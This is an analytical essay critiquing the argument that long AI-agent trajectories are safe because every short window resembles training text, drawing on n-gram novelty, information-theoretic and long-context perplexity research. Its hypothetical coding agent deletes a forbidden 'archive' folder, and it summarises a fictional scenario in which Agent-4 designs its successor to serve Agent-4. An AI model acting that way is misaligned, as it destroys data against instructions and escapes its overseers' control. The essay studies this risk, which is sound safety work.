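# The local-window argument that long language-model trajectories are not novel

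## The argument and its four premises

The local-window argument is an informal, optimistic reply to a concern about AI agents that work for a long time without a break. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge but finite body of text. When it works as an agent, with tools and a task, it can produce a record hundreds of thousands of words long, and that record as a whole may resemble nothing in the training text. Machine-learning systems often behave unpredictably on material unlike their training data, so a very long run looks like a reason for concern. According to the local-window argument, any short stretch of the record looks ordinary, and the model chooses its next words based mainly on the stretch just before them, so it is never working with unfamiliar material.

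### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a part of a word. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts the first Harry Potter novel as roughly 75,000 words and 100,000 tokens, which makes a token about three quarters of a word. Everything the model can read at a given moment is its context. From the context the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds of this. If $x_t$ stands for the token at position $t$, the probability that the model gives to a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

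$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is conditioned on all the preceding text. The local-window argument is in effect a claim about how much of that text matters.

When a model works as an agent, it writes only part of the text in its context. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives the model tools and manages the exchange. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model reads that result like any other text. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including instructions, the model's outputs, tool results and replies, in order. If the trajectory outgrows the context, the scaffold has to drop or summarize older parts, so the context may not contain the whole trajectory. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed during the run, so the same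 function produces the fiftieth token and the two-hundred-thousandth. Any difference between early and late behavior then has to come from the context or from random sampling.

Developers set the weights in training. In the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token of existing documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. Later stages add example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the choices that led to a good score. The training distribution is the statistical source of all this material, and it makes some kinds of text likely and others rare. An input is in-distribution if the training data made that kind of input likely, even if those exact words never appeared. Researchers also call behavior in-distribution, meaning that training on such inputs produced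 it. The two senses are easy to confuse, and the local-window argument shifts from one to the other on the way to its conclusion.

A window is a short unbroken stretch of a trajectory, usually the most recent tokens. The analyst defines the window, but the model can read its whole context, and nothing in that context marks where the window begins.

Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's data-processing software. Its instructions begin by forbidding it to touch the folder "archive", which holds the only copy of some old records. The agent reads files, edits code, runs tests, and edits again when it sees errors. After 200,000 tokens, about the length of two Harry Potter novels, the disk is full and a test fails. The project's documentation recommends a routine clean-up command that deletes every folder nobody has opened for ninety days, including "archive". The last few thousand tokens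 of the trajectory contain an error message, a list of folders and the recommended command. Programmers have posted a great many passages like this online. The ban is outside that window, but it is still in the context, where the model can read it.

### Why length has become a practical matter

Runs of this size fit easily into existing systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, has a context of 1 million tokens, five times what the coding example needs, and Epoch AI estimates that context lengths grow 30-fold a year. An agent that works with images can still fill a million tokens quickly. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens a screenshot, they cover about half an hour of computer use. Text is far more compact. Epoch AI estimates that a year of a person's reading and thinking at work would come to about 35 million tokens.

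The length of the tasks that agents complete is harder to state in one number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimate was 46%. These are internal estimates about the company's own products, but the tasks are real work, and the success rate on the longer tasks rose steeply within seven months.

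The better-known measure is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. The updated plot includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which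 relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

A time horizon measures difficulty, not the length of a trajectory, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Its scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

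How METR measures task length bears directly on the local-window argument. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is long because its later steps depend on the earlier ones. It is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

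To some extent, developers do train on runs as long as the ones they deploy, and longer contexts let them train on longer ones. But Epoch AI points out that if a run takes weeks, researchers wait weeks to learn whether a change to the training method helped. Some deployed agents will therefore probably keep running for longer than anything in their training, and what happens past that length will remain an open question even as developers train on longer runs.

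### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Every window of a long trajectory resembles training text.
2. The model's next output depends almost only on the recent window. So each step is in-distribution.
3. A run of in-distribution steps is in-distribution as a whole.
4. In-distribution behavior is as safe as the behavior that developers have already tested.

The four premises imply that a long trajectory is no more dangerous than the short ones people have tested, even if it looks strange as a whole.

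The idea behind the argument is partly right. Almost every email, program and novel is a sequence of words that nobody has written before, yet language models routinely handle new documents. They could not do so if each text had to match a training document in full. The model somehow puts familiar parts together, and an advocate of the argument can fairly ask why the two-hundred-thousandth token should be any different from the two-thousandth. A random stretch of the coding agent's log looks like part of a person's ordinary working day, with a failed test, a corrected line and a passing test. The length of a trajectory alone is therefore not yet an objection to the argument.

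The premises are claims of quite different kinds, and evidence for one of them does little for the rest. That every window resembles training text is a claim about data, which one could check without running the model on the full trajectory at all. That the next output depends almost only on the window is a claim about the model. Write $k$ for the length of the window in tokens, and it becomes

$$p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\approx p(x_t\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_{t-1})$$

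where the right-hand side is what the model would predict if it could read only the last $k$ tokens. For the simplest language models of earlier decades, which looked up the last few words in a table of counts, the two sides are equal by construction. Modern models can read their whole context, so for them the approximation has to be shown.

Premise 3 is about how steps combine, and it would need an argument even for a model that satisfied the first two premises perfectly. Premise 4 introduces safety. It assumes that familiar behavior was good to begin with and that the tests covered the kind of situation the agent now faces.

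The argument also depends on the window length $k$, which informal versions leave unspecified. If the window is very short, say five tokens, premise 1 is nearly trivial, since almost any five tokens of sensible text closely resemble something in the training data. But no one believes that a modern model writes working software from its last five tokens. If the window is as long as the context, premise 2 is trivial because the model has nothing else to read, but premise 1 then amounts to the claim that the entire trajectory resembles training text, which is the point in dispute. The argument needs a single window length at which both premises are true. It is not obvious that one exists, and the right length could differ from one step to the next.

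The word "almost" in premise 2 also matters. Over 200,000 tokens, a model might predict nearly every next token well from the window alone and still need the distant text in a few places. Those places would barely affect an average over all steps. The coding example has one such place, and the old records depend on it.

That example also shows a tension between premise 2 and the conclusion it supports. Suppose the premise is exactly true when the agent reaches the clean-up command. Nothing in the window then distinguishes "archive" from any other stale folder, so the agent does what the familiar text makes likely and runs the command, deleting the records even though every step was ordinary. If the agent spares the folder, it is normally because a sentence from 200,000 tokens earlier affected its choice, and the premise is then false at that step.

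An advocate could reply that a well-built agent keeps notes and periodically repeats its constraints, so the ban may reappear inside the window, and that the folder's name might itself prompt some caution. These points are reasonable for particular runs. But if a reminder keeps the run safe, the run still depends on earlier text, because an agent writes a reminder about "archive" only if the original ban, or an earlier copy of it, influenced the agent at the time of writing. Repeated copying can carry a distant instruction forward even when each step covers a short distance, but a copy can also be missed or garbled.

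### Who argues this way

No named author seems to have published the full argument, and the four premises are a reconstruction. They are what someone would have to believe to get from "every piece looks normal" to "the whole is safe".

Similar arguments appear in public debate. In one forum comment, a sceptic of AI catastrophe starts from the idea that the best guide to a model's abilities is what it saw often in training, and doubts that a model would carry out a long series of harmful steps. This reasoning also relies on familiarity, but the commenter was reassured because they thought models were too weak to do much that was new, and noted that models could not yet replace a junior programmer. The local-window argument is supposed to hold even for very capable models.

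An online exchange about *AI 2027* is more telling. *AI 2027*, co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. It predicts that such AI will have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, according to a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the scenario, an AI system called Agent-4, a collective with many conflicting drives, designs its successor to make the world safe for Agent-4. One commenter cited this passage as an example of a system whose preferences carry over from one piece of work to the next. A second commenter, who was sceptical of the scenario, replied that Agent-4 is a special case. It is more than a set of weights, because the story has merged its work into what amounts to a single causally connected run. The sceptic granted that if an agent ran alone for many times longer than it ever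 did in training, its behavior would be more likely to drift, though it might also just become incoherent.

The concession is notable because it came from a sceptic of the scenario, who had every reason to use the local-window argument at this point and did not. The sceptic instead argued that the situation is unlikely to arise, because developers have no real need to join contexts together in this way. Anyone who turned out to be wrong about that, including the sceptic, should become at least slightly more pessimistic. The concession is weak evidence about models, since neither commenter offered an experiment on runs of that length. It does show that a thoughtful doubter can find the worry about long runs natural and take little comfort from each step looking normal.

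The two disagreed about whether such runs will exist. The first commenter agreed that short, fresh runs would matter much more if nobody solved continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning after release, but thought someone probably would, since the labs are openly working on it. Another participant expected AI systems to share a large store of memories and synchronize it often, at least by the time they had fully automated AI research.

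Epoch AI gives a reason to take the prospect of long runs seriously. One route to continual learning is to keep the weights fixed and give the model a context long enough to hold months of experience, so it can learn from its earlier successes and corrections. Developers who take this route want text from far back in the trajectory to change what the model does next, and premise 2 is false to the extent that they succeed.

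## What it means for a stretch of text to be familiar

According to Premise 1, every window of a long trajectory resembles training text. "Resembles" can mean at least four things here. The window's exact string may occur in the training data, the model may give the window a high probability, the window may be typical of the training distribution, or the model may represent it internally much as it represents training text. A window can be familiar in one sense and unfamiliar in another, so anyone making the local-window argument has to say which sense they mean and use it throughout.

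### Four senses of familiarity

The exact-string sense is the strictest, and anyone who has the training data can check it by searching. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool for the OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the models, publishes all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training text. The tool's index sorts every position in that text by the words that follow it, so finding a string works much like finding a word in a dictionary.

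Probability is a matter of degree, usually measured by surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and the surprisal of a window is the sum over its tokens. A plain English sentence can have low surprisal even if nobody has written it before. A serial number that occurs once in the training data may still have very high surprisal, because the model never learned it. Even so, the first two senses tend to coincide. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, tested how well Pythia-12B, an open model, predicted the last token of many strings. For strings longer than ten tokens, its prediction error was roughly half as large when the whole string occurred in the training data, though such strings may also be easier to predict for other reasons.

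A typical text has about as much surprisal as samples from the distribution usually have. If samples average $H$ bits per token, a window of $n$ tokens is typical when

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_n)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. A text can therefore fail by being too predictable as well as by being too surprising. Take a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable record of 1,000 throws is 1,000 heads, yet the chance of that record is below 1 in $10^{45}$. Real records nearly always contain around 100 tails. Each of them is less probable than the all-heads record, but there are enormously many of them.

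*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea to explain a puzzle about image models. A model trained on photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than it gave its own training images, but it never generated a house number.

In the fourth sense, two passages are close if the model internally turns them into similar long lists of numbers. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, approximate this by using a separate model to make the lists. They compared the output of the small SmolLM models with the models' entire training corpus, in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. When a SmolLM model continued 1,000 tokens of human text, its continuation was about as close to the corpus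 as new human writing was. This method finds paraphrases that a string search would miss. But it measures closeness with the separate model's lists, and a SmolLM model might process two passages with similar lists quite differently.

A sentence repeated a thousand times shows how these senses differ. If the result is 20,000 tokens long, that exact string almost certainly occurs nowhere in the training data. Merrill and colleagues found that even the word "n-gram" four times in a row is missing from Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens. Yet after a few repetitions a model expects the next one, and surprisal falls close to zero. If ordinary prose averages 3 bits a token, 20,000 tokens of it have a total surprisal of 60,000 bits, whereas the repeated sentence might have a few hundred. The model then assigns the repetition a far higher probability than any particular chapter of that length, although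 text like it is very rare in the training distribution. For this reason, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) warn in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that text can score well on a probability measure simply because it repeats itself. An agent that keeps running the same failing command produces windows of this kind.

Typicality also has problems. A strict test would reject a software licence because the text is almost fully predictable after its opening words, even though licences are common in training data. The theory works well for many independent draws from one source, but a text corpus mixes sources whose average predictability differs widely. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes the typical set as hard to define beyond simple cases and reports that nobody had yet made the idea work for judging single samples.

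A typicality test also measures only how surprising a text is. Nalisnick and colleagues note that their test may fail to detect a foreign source if the source's typical outputs all fall inside the model's typical set. In the coding example, a log in which the agent deletes "archive" could have the same surprisal per token as one in which it deletes a folder of temporary files.

### How soon a window becomes new

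In the exact-string sense, familiarity runs out quickly as windows get longer. Suppose that text averages 3 bits of surprisal per token. A typical window of $n$ tokens then has a probability of about $2^{-3n}$, so there are about $2^{3n}$ such windows. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or about $2^{44}$, contains at most that many windows of any one length, because each has to start at a different token. The two numbers meet when

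$$2^{3n}=2^{44},\qquad n\approx 15.$$

Most of the likely windows longer than about 15 tokens therefore never appear verbatim in the corpus. At 20 tokens there are $2^{60}$ likely windows, and the corpus can contain at most one in 65,000 of them. A corpus a thousand times larger would raise the 15-token threshold by only about three tokens.

This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the 3 bits are an assumption. Merrill and colleagues derive a more careful bound. Suppose that at a share $r$ of positions no possible next token has a probability above $q$. A new window of $n$ tokens then has at most a $q^{rn}$ chance of matching any particular string. A corpus of $|C|$ tokens offers at most $|C|$ strings to match, so

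$$p(\text{window is new})\ge 1-|C|\,q^{rn}.$$

They set $r$ at 0.9 and the surprisal at 1.8 bits, so $q=2^{-1.8}$. Their corpus is the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models. On these assumptions, almost all windows of 23 tokens or more should be new. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a threshold of about 27 tokens.

When researchers search real corpora, they find that windows become new at much shorter lengths than that. McCoy and colleagues used a training set of 103 million words from Wikipedia. In human-written articles outside that set, 6% of two-word strings and 31% of three-word strings were new. In text that their models generated, strings of more than six words were almost always new. Merrill and colleagues ran the same kind of search with about three thousand times as much training text. In Reddit posts and scientific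 papers written after the Pile's cutoff date, 5% of two-token strings and 98% of ten-token strings were new. In text generated by Pythia-12B, 93% of ten-token strings were new. For each token in a set of unseen documents, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how much of the text just before it also occurred in a corpus of 360 billion tokens. The median match was six tokens long.

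*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses a corpus closer to present training sets, Dolma 3, the roughly 6 trillion tokens on which the model OLMo 3 was trained. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, 826 appeared there whole, so a complete short sentence is quite often familiar in the strictest sense. Prompts that did not appear whole in the study's corpora still shared stretches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with them, though the prompts were short, which limited the length of any match.

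The estimate of 15 tokens is thus too generous to the advocate, probably mainly because 3 bits is an average for tokens that have plenty of text before them. The first tokens of a window are much harder to predict without that earlier text, so there are far more than $2^{3n}$ short windows. If the first five tokens averaged 7 bits each, they would use up 35 of the 38 bits that the Pile's size allows.

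Long matches are rare, so people use them to look for copying. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, treats a shared run of 13 words or tokens as a sign that a model may have memorized a human story. By that standard, it flagged 0.63% of GPT-5.4's stories and 0.66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

### What the looser senses assume

Windows of four or five tokens are usually familiar word for word, but they contain little information about the situation. In the *Infini-gram* study, a program looked up the last four tokens in the corpus and predicted whatever had usually followed them. It predicted about 29% of next tokens correctly, and 47% when it used the longest available match instead. In the coding example, it takes at least a few hundred tokens to learn what has gone wrong and which command the documentation recommends. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues,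 2025) reports that models can make most of their correct predictions from 32 to 96 tokens, but even windows of that length usually have no verbatim match in the corpus.

For any window long enough to be useful, the advocate needs one of the looser senses, in which a window is familiar because it is typical or because its content is close to that of training text. These senses are reasonable, but they change the premise. Whether an exact string occurs in the training data depends on the data alone. A new window's closeness to old ones is reassuring only if we assume that the model will behave on it as it did on them. That is an assumption about generalization, and the argument was supposed to establish how well the model generalizes on long runs.

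The optimist can answer that ordinary new documents are just as unseen, as the 98% figure for fresh Reddit posts and papers confirms, and models handle them very well. Novel strings alone cannot be a reason to worry about agents, because they would be an equally good reason to worry about a model that summarizes this morning's news.

This reply defeats the simple objection that long trajectories contain unseen strings. It gives less support to premise 1, because the new documents come from the same kinds of sources as the training data. Merrill and colleagues chose Reddit posts and papers because the Pile has plenty of both. Developers can set some of that material aside, measure how well the model predicts it, and expect similar results on other text from those sources. A window from a long agent run comes from a different source, which mixes the model's own output with whatever its tools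 return. If developers trained the model on many similar runs, they can expect similar results there too. If they did not, good performance on news articles is only indirect evidence about the run. String counts cannot be used to determine which case applies, since gibberish scores as high as a sound new report. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scores quality alongside originality for that reason.

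### Tool output, error logs and notes

These studies measured prose, code and model samples, not the logs of working agents, so applying them to agents takes some inference. They do suggest that text from machines repeats itself over much longer stretches than prose does. Pythia-12B wrote a 64-token piece of a standard software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. When Barmina and colleagues let OLMo 3 write without a prompt, 41% of its outputs shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data. Of 100 matching outputs they inspected, 72 were code or coding exercises. With everyday sentences as prompts, fewer than 1% of outputs in any of their tests contained a match that long. *Mimir* (2026), a report on a small language model, found many numerical sequences, formulas and pieces of code among the longer matches in two of its four collections of training data.

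Tool output probably contains much of this repeated text. The first lines of an error report, the layout of a test summary and the message that a disk is full all occur in many forum posts. They are mixed with file paths, times, version numbers and identifiers that exist nowhere else. Git, a program that many developers use to track changes to code, commonly labels each change with 40 characters, each with 16 possible values, so a label carries 160 bits of surprisal. A new label has almost certainly never occurred before, and the model could not have predicted it, but it is typical of a programmer's log and gives no cause for concern.

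The repeated parts of a log are also the least informative. The message about the full disk is the same on every computer, while the list of folders, which shows what the agent could lose, is new. An agent may also use a company's in-house tool, or one that appeared after the model's training ended. The layout of the tool's output may then be unfamiliar too, and premise 1 could fail for such a window in all four senses. How often this happens depends on the deployment, and a developer could check fairly easily by comparing samples of tool output with the training data.

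A model's own notes seem to be the best case for the local-window argument. The model wrote them, so it must have assigned them a reasonably high probability. They may even be familiar word for word, depending on how the program chooses tokens. Many programs lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Merrill and colleagues found that halving the temperature reduced the share of new ten-token strings in Pythia-12B's output from 93% to 71%.

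An agent's notes are probable under the model given everything it could read when it wrote them. Suppose the agent labelled three failed repairs A, B and C early in the run, and 100,000 tokens later it writes "same failure as B, leave archive alone for now". Given the whole trajectory, the note is easy to predict. In a window by itself, it looks like ordinary programmer's shorthand, similar to thousands of notes in the training data, but a reader can't tell from the window what B was or how long "for now" lasts. Because the agent reads its old notes when it writes new ones, small oddities in them may accumulate over a long run.

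## How much prediction needs only nearby text

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from the statistics of text. A theorem and several measurements suggest that someone who sees only the last stretch of a document can usually predict the next token about as well as someone who has read all of it. This support is indirect, because the premise is about models. But training rewards a model for predicting text, so if distant tokens seldom improve predictions, training does little to make the model rely on them.

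### The short-memory theorem

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove the theorem. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps in predicting another. If $H(Y)$ is the average surprisal of $Y$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is its average surprisal for someone who already knows $X$, then

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose the early part of a log determines which of eight equally likely file names will appear later, and gives no other information about what follows. The early and late parts then have 3 bits of mutual information. For a long text, let $I$ be the mutual information between the text before a given point and the text after it, averaged over all points. The theorem is easiest to state in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

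Now compare two ideal predictors. Both know the true statistics of the source, but one has read the entire past and the other sees only the last $k$ tokens. If $p$ is the first one's prediction and $q$ is the second one's, the KL divergence between them is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the extra surprisal that the window reader can expect at the next token. Sharan and colleagues show that, averaged over all positions,

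$$\text{average KL error}\le\frac{I}{k}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a token that surprises the window reader but not the full-history reader must carry information about the text the window reader missed. Someone who opens a novel at page 200 may be surprised that a character limps, but will expect the limp from then on. The missing pages hold only $I$ nats of information about what follows, which limits how often they can cause surprise.

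Suppose a reader starts at the first token of a block of $k$ tokens. At each token, this reader's expected extra surprisal equals the information that the token gives about the text before the block, beyond what earlier tokens in the block gave. The total over the block is at most $I$, so the average per token is at most $I/k$. A reader who always sees the last $k$ tokens has at least as much context at every position in the block, so this second reader does no worse on average.

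If past and future share 100 nats of information, a window of $100/0.1=1{,}000$ tokens is enough for an average error of 0.1 nats per token. At that error, a predictor that sees only this window gives the true next token about 90% of the probability given by one that sees the full history, taking the geometric mean over tokens.

The bound does not depend on how far back the relevant text is. For example, a source might repeat a fixed sequence of a million zeros and ones forever. Each symbol copies the one a million steps earlier, but someone who knows the sequence can predict the next symbol once they work out their place in it. That takes at most 20 bits of information, which a few dozen recent symbols will normally supply. An advocate of the local-window argument can say that agents' logs are similar. The last few thousand tokens usually show which project the agent is working on, which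 file it has open and what just went wrong, so the window contains evidence of much of the useful past.

How useful this guarantee is depends on $I$, which is unknown for real agent runs and could easily be large. A Git label carries 160 bits, or 111 nats. If a label appears early in a run and the agent has to type it again much later, that label alone adds 111 nats to the mutual information at every point in between, which is more than the 100 nats in the example. If, at a typical point in the run, ten earlier labels still had to be typed again, the same guarantee would need a window of about 11,000 tokens for those labels alone. Sharan and colleagues also construct sources for which no window much shorter than the theorem's is enough.

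The ideal window reader also knows the true statistics of every possible window, which no real predictor does. For a real predictor, the bound becomes $I/k$ plus the predictor's average error in predicting from windows of length $k$. Premise 2 requires the first term to be small, and the familiar windows of premise 1 are supposed to keep the second small. Lengthening the window lowers the first term but makes the second harder to control. Almost every window of 1,000 tokens is new, so no one could learn the statistics of such windows by counting. Sharan and colleagues show that for some sources every efficient method needs an exponential amount of data, given a plausible but unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers. Language models do predict well from thousands of tokens, so ordinary text must be easier to learn to predict than those sources. The theorem does not explain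 why, and the explanation has to come from how models generalize.

### How far back models need to look

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and ordinary text may need much shorter windows than it suggests. In December 2025, Vakilian and colleagues measured how much shorter. They cut a document at some point and look for the shortest stretch before the cut that lets a model predict the true next token $x_t$ correctly and confidently. They call its length the minimal context length:

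$$\mathrm{MCL}=\min\{\ell:\ \hat{x}(\ell)=x_t\ \text{ and }\ p_1(\ell)-p_2(\ell)\ge 0.2\}.$$

Here $\hat{x}(\ell)$ is the model's most probable next token given only the last $\ell$ tokens, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of its top two tokens.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B) on six collections of documents. Three collections held shorter texts (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages) and three held longer ones (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters). They took 100 documents from each collection and cut each document at 100 places. At each cut, they showed the model the last 32 tokens first, then added earlier text in steps. For sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, about one short paragraph.

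The pattern held for smaller Llama models, in eight languages, and for medical, mathematical and Python texts. It was slightly stronger in a small test on reasoning that another language model had written. This supports the local-window argument, since much of the text that agents process is their own reasoning.

However, Vakilian and colleagues calculated the figure only from tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently. This excludes places where several continuations were reasonable and places where the model was wrong, perhaps because it failed to use text from much earlier. Apart from the small test on reasoning, people wrote the documents, and the longest sequences were about a thirtieth as long as the coding agent's run.

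A second limit matters more for premise 2, which equates two whole probability distributions. Minimal context length checks only whether the top choice is right, but the program sometimes draws the second or third choice. The researchers therefore also looked for the shortest window whose distribution came close to the full-context one, using a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. By this measure, the share of predictions that 96 tokens could settle fell from 75% to 36% for Llama-3-8B on government reports. With 64 tokens, it fell from 81% to 45% on news articles and from 78% to 32% on Wikipedia. Many of these differences are probably harmless, such as a shift between two synonyms. Still, this measure is close to what premise 2 claims, and by it a paragraph of context was too short for more than half of the predictions on all three kinds of text.

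The number of predictions that need a given length of context also falls slowly, roughly as a power of that length, with an exponent of 2 to 2.5 in the shorter documents and 1.5 to 2 in the longer ones. If the exponent is 2, making the window a hundred times longer leaves a hundredth as many predictions that need more context, but if it is 1.5, a tenth as many remain. A curve like this has no natural length at which the window could be cut without losing some predictions.

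### What an average leaves out

Suppose premise 2 holds about as well as anyone could hope. Out of every 10,000 tokens, the window is as good as the full context for 9,999. The last one is a decision that depends on a distant instruction. With the full context the right token is certain, but from the window alone two tokens look equally likely. The error at that step is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, so the average error is

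$$\frac{0.69}{10{,}000}\approx 0.00007\ \text{nats per token}.$$

This is about 1,400 times smaller than the 0.1 nats in the earlier example, and hardly anyone would notice it in a model's average score. The local predictor still gets the decision wrong half the time. A run of 200,000 tokens would contain twenty such decisions, and the local predictor would have about a one in a million chance of getting them all right.

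The theorem cannot rule out errors this small. If past and future share 100 nats of information, guaranteeing an average error of 0.00007 requires a window of over 1.4 million tokens, seven times the length of the whole run. The bound is also an average over all the texts the source might produce, so errors could be much larger on a rare kind of run. Finally, the bound applies to predicting existing text, whereas an agent writes its own, so its errors can affect later steps.

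In the coding example, the odds are worse than even because everything in the window makes the clean-up command more likely. Suppose a predictor limited to the window assigns a 1% probability to the token that would spare "archive", while one whose context includes the ban assigns it 100%. The first predictor's extra loss on that token is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over 200,000 tokens, that is about 0.00002 nats per token.

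When they published the theorem, Sharan and colleagues noted that, for tasks where distant text is important, it can be read as the negative result "that average error is not a good metric for training and evaluating models". A predictor that ignores distant text can score well on such a metric if there are not too many long-range dependencies. Their example is *Sunspring*, a short film with a script written by a neural network. Most lines make sense individually, but there is no plot. They suggest scoring a predictor only at chosen steps, which for language would resemble a question-answering test. They also suggest giving more credit for uncommon words, although they suspect that a similar theorem would hold for that score.

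The advocate can fairly point to the "almost" in premise 2, but then the next line of the argument must be weakened to "almost every step is in-distribution", and the safety conclusion depends on the exceptions being unimportant. Counting the exceptions cannot show that they are unimportant, because the steps that need distant text may well be the ones where a plan, a promise or a prohibition matters.

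### Finding the tokens that need distant text

Researchers who build long-context models met the same problem in their standard measure, perplexity. It is the exponential of the average surprisal in nats:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On short texts, a lower perplexity goes with better results on practical tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this link is much weaker on long texts. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) gave an early demonstration with LLaMA2, which has a context of only 4,096 tokens but had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for far longer contexts.

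Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found that perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability because it averages over all tokens. In their test, LongEval, a model has to find a number recorded on one line of a very long list. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, so a model can predict it without using the list, and only the number depends on the distant line. Perplexity on the number tokens tracked the models' accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to it.

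In ordinary text nobody has marked which tokens depend on distant material. To find them, the researchers compare a strong model's prediction from the full context with its prediction from a short window:

$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_t)=\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})-\ln p(x_t\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The long-short difference is a token's log-probability given the full context minus its log-probability given only the nearby text. A token counts as a key token if this difference is above 2, which means the full context makes the token more than seven times as probable. The model must also give it a probability of more than about 14% with the full context, which removes tokens that are hard to predict even then. On LongEval, these two conditions picked out the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2, and most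 had a difference below 0.5.

Fang and colleagues then recomputed perplexity on the key tokens of government reports, with a window of 4,096 tokens, and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a useful measure should correlate with the benchmark scores at close to −1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with key-token perplexity |
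|---|---:|---:|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

The small set of tokens that the average drowns out thus predicts fairly well how a model will do on tasks with long inputs.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger count. It used 10,000 government reports, cut to about 32,768 tokens each, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and the same 4,096-token window. Key tokens made up 1.42% of the total, which is roughly what the power law predicts. If 25% of predictions need more than 96 tokens, exponents between 1.5 and 2 imply that 0.6% to 4% need more than 4,096. The two studies used different criteria, so the agreement is only a rough check.

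With a window of a few thousand tokens, only 1.42% of predictions in these reports clearly depended on text before the window. This is probably the most favorable number available for the local-window argument. At a quarter of all positions, the true token was easy to predict and the model did better with the window alone, so distant text can slightly worsen predictions. But 1.42% is still 466 tokens in an average report, and the count in individual reports ranged from 6 to 7,127.

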